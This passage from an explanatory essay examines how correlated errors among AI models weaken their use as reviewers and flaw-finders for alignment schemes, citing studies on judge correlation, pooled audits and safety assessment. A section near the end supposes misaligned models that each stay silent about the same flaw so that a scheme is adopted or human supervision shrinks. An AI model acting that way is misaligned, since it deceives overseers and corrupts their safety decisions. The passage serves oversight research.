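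Every added model also sends false reports. Suppose that each model reports a nonexistent flaw in 20% of sound schemes, and that reviewers wrongly accept 5% of those reports. Among 100 schemes, half of them flawed, one model finds 40 of the flawed ones, two find 44.4 and three find 44.9. Each model also sends ten false reports, which reviewers have to investigate and which lead them to reject half a sound scheme on average. The third model therefore exposes about 0.5 more flawed schemes and causes reviewers to reject about 0.5 more sound ones. It may still be worth adding, because adopting a flawed scheme is worse than rejecting a sound one, but a tenth model would add ten more false reports and find almost no new flaws.

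### How often different models make the same errors

Most measurements of how far models' errors depend on each other come from a related task, in which language models judge answers and researchers compare the verdicts with trusted labels. The researchers report the correlation $\rho$ between two models' errors, which is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items.

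Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Among six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.44. The invented example of two searchers with a shared blind spot has the same correlation, so it isn't extreme. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

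A correlation can be converted into an effective number of independent judges. For $n$ judges it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which gives 1.9 for the six leading models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth 2.2 independent judges. At that level of correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that even 32 models amounted to only about two effective votes on tasks of this kind.

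These figures describe voting, where correct judges have to outnumber mistaken ones. A search needs only one model to succeed, so the rate at which all the models fail on the same item is a better guide. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The most accurate judge made 282 errors, and adding the other eight judges would not have helped on nearly a fifth of them. The right answer was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so the models' reading may have been defensible on some of the 51.

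More capable models seem to share more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 models. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the paper's measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues caution that they tested only multiple-choice questions.

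In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than if they had guessed. The rate was 60% rather than 33% in the collection with 71 models, and 42% rather than 13% in the one with 349. A second model independently reporting the same flaw is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

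Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In the same study, two models from one company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after accounting for accuracy and other features. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and Garg's team knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's.

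Weaker models may add more. The correlation between a leading model and a small, openly available one was only 0.07. If that figure carried over to searching, adding a weak model that misses half of all flaws would cut the share a strong model misses from 20% to about 11.4%, almost as much as adding a second strong model would. But the small models chose the better response only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A lucky guess counts as a right answer in such a test but doesn't produce a witness for a flaw.

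*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also found that a panel became more accurate when judges ranked 15th to 32nd replaced some of the top six, because the top judges largely duplicated one another. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that a majority vote of strong and weak models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. This matters less in a search for flaws, because the weak models can't outvote the strong ones.

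Similarity between models can also bias how they check each other's reports. Goel and colleagues had models grade each other's answers and found that they favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). A model that shares an oracle's mistakes might be too ready to confirm the oracle's false counterexamples.

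### What pooled reviews and audits find

Scientific reviewing is closer to searching a scheme for flaws, because reviewers decide for themselves what to criticise. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Two criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers made the same point 21% of the time when both reviewers were AIs, 3% when both were people, and 5% when one was an AI and the other a person.

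One AI reviewer repeated 27% of the human criticisms, and the three together repeated 46%. If the three had been independent, they would have repeated about 61%. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the human reviewers could make any number of criticisms, while the AIs could make at most five each. The AIs also all had the same instructions, so they probably concentrated on the most prominent problems.

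The AIs did make some criticisms that no human reviewer had made. These were 26% of the AIs' criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of them to be correct. This suggests that people should search for flaws alongside the models, without seeing the models' reports first.

Someone then has to read all the reports. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a typical review by a GPT model contained 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in a human review. It still covered only 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that the study classed as essential.

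Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of repeated searches. A small Claude model wrote short programs. Dong collected 110 that passed a visible set of tests but failed a hidden set, and 150 that passed both. AI auditors then read each program several times separately, along with the task description and visible tests, and decided whether it had a fault serious enough to block it. The last two columns assume equal numbers of defective and correct programs.

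| Separate readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Chance that a flagged program is defective | Chance that an unflagged program is defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, by one model | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 70% | 48% |
| Eight, by the same model | 30.0% | 16.0% | 65% | 45% |
| Twenty, by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 57% | 45% |

The 4.5% figure follows from a ratio that Dong gives, and the chances of a defect are simple arithmetic. Pooling found many more defects, but twenty readings without a flag lowered the chance of a defect only from 50% to 45%, because the auditors also flagged so many correct programs. If people could check the flags and dismiss every false one, the chance of a defect in a program without a valid flag would fall to 34%. The benefit of pooling therefore depends heavily on how well people can check the flags.

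In forty readings, models from six families never flagged 32 of the 110 defective programs. For 25 of the 32, two AI raters judged that the task description didn't settle what the hidden tests required, so the auditors may have missed those defects because they had no way to recognise them, rather than because they shared a blind spot. A vague alignment scheme poses the same problem, since nobody can show that a case satisfies an assumption the scheme never states clearly.

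One model's settings made its eight readings nearly identical, so the twenty readings amounted to fewer than twenty separate attempts. Some programs that were flagged but counted as correct may have had faults that the hidden tests missed. An AI agent designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated anything. The main figures don't depend on a model's opinion, however, because the hidden tests determined which programs counted as defective.

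### When honest but correlated errors mislead a safety assessment

Researchers eventually have to combine many results into a decision about whether an AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can go catastrophically wrong even if no model is scheming, by which they mean covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument has five premises:

1. Before deploying a new AI, researchers need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that it isn't scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
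2. Producing the estimate takes judgements that people get systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous AI to see what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine results whose errors are correlated.
3. An AI trained on people's judgements learns their mistakes, which people then fail to notice in its work. Even if every individual result is correct, researchers reach the wrong conclusion if they treat correlated results as independent.
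4. Errors are harder to catch in research by AIs than in research by people. Training favours work that looks right to reviewers, and AIs can make unfamiliar mistakes or use arguments that people can't follow. They also produce more than people can read, and they share weights and training data.
5. Alignment lacks the safe feedback that lets other sciences correct such errors in time.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the third premise with ten papers that each give evidence that an AI isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AIs behave. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of scheming, and a scheming AI would pass each paper's test half the time, while an honest one always passes. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming AI would pass every test. Ten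 passes then leave a 9% chance of scheming, because the papers can share a blind spot just as separate models can.

The second and third premises seem hard to deny, and they also apply to human researchers. The evidence for the fourth is mixed. Measurements of shared errors and overlapping reviews support the claim that AI research will be more correlated, but Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. They expect this to change as tasks become harder to check. They argue only that a disaster could happen this way and don't estimate how likely it is.

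This problem largely doesn't affect a real counterexample with a good witness, because the counterexample refutes a scheme on its own. But when ten models find no flaw, their results are ten pieces of correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlation: the AIs, the people who review their work, and the methods and assumptions a field shares. Adding models from other developers addresses only the first source. If every model receives the same misleading description of a scheme, they may all overlook the same flaw.

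They suggest several remedies, and each has limits:

- Researchers could draw a belief network, a diagram of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This helps only with dependencies that somebody has noticed. A group of results can depend on one another even if no two of them do when compared in pairs.
- They could base the assessment on a few key results, which are easier to combine, but then they have to trust whoever selects them.
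- An AI could replace a large body of research with a few new results that people can check. Researchers would score these by how well another AI could predict the original conclusions from them. But if the original conclusions share an error, a faithful replacement would reproduce it.
- Researchers could test whether AIs combine correlated evidence correctly, for example by having them forecast related events. They could also have one AI hide errors in a set of papers while people with AI help try to find them.
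- They could develop oversight methods that handle correlated uncertainty, which Bowkis and colleagues think existing ones don't do satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate does ask for probabilities that reflect how subclaims depend on one another, but it can't check whether the prover's evidence is really independent.

Most of these projects need practice problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge but novices can't, and finished research too recent to be in a model's training data. Success on such problems might not carry over to questions that no expert can judge.

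### Models that choose to stay silent

Misaligned models could also withhold the same flaw without communicating. Each would have to find the flaw, prefer that people adopt the scheme anyway, and consider silence worth the risk of looking incompetent or dishonest. A model that expects another to report the flaw gains little by hiding it. The models are therefore most likely to all stay silent if they have compatible goals and expect each other to stay silent, or if each hides such flaws whatever the others do.

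Copies of the same model meet these conditions most easily, because they have the same goals and tend to answer questions the same way. Asking one oracle five times may reveal flaws it missed the first time, but it is a poor safeguard against deliberate withholding.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each model has a 30% chance of hiding every flaw and otherwise misses 20% of flaws by mistake. One model fails to report the flaw in about 44% of flawed schemes. If three models hide and miss flaws independently, all three fail to report it in about 8.5%. If a common cause makes all three hide flaws or none of them, the figure is about 31%, even though their honest mistakes are still independent.

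Using models from different developers, trained on different data, makes a common cause less likely. But developers use similar methods and much of the same public text, so their models might acquire similar goals. The measured correlations are between the models' mistakes, so they don't show whether the models share goals. Models with different goals could also all have reason to hide flaws in a particular scheme, for instance if its failure would leave all of them with less human supervision.

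A weaker model may be easier to trust if researchers have good evidence that it couldn't keep up a deception. It can expose a stronger model that hides a simple flaw. But if only the strongest models can find a certain flaw, researchers must rely on models they don't trust to disclose it.

### Making the searches less alike

Researchers can also vary how the models search. When Dong told an auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective programs in a single reading instead of 10, though it may also have flagged more of the correct programs. But superficial changes may achieve little. Hossain and colleagues asked some judges to pick the better response directly and others to score both responses first. On their main data set, errors were as correlated between judges that used different formats as between judges that used the same one.

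Adding a different kind of checker can help more than adding another language model. Dong tested a program that traced every number in a scientific report back to its source. It caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared consistently throughout. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. In data tables with 140 planted faults, a fixed set of rules caught 92 and the auditor caught 65, but together they caught 112. A formal proof checker or a small experiment could similarly supplement language models in checking an alignment scheme, wherever the scheme is precise enough.

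To measure how dependent the searches are, researchers can give every model the same planted flaws and count those that all of them miss. With 50 planted flaws and two models that each miss 20%, about two flaws should escape both models if their misses are independent, and five or six if the models share a blind spot covering 10% of the flaws. One test of this size can't reliably distinguish these cases, so researchers would need several hundred flaws.

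Testers should check which flaws the models miss together, rather than rely on an average correlation. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the reference labels to imitate a group of judges failing together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent even though their majority decisions had become less reliable. Even a large test can't measure any blind spots that models have picked up from human writing, because people wouldn't know to plant the flaws that fall in them.
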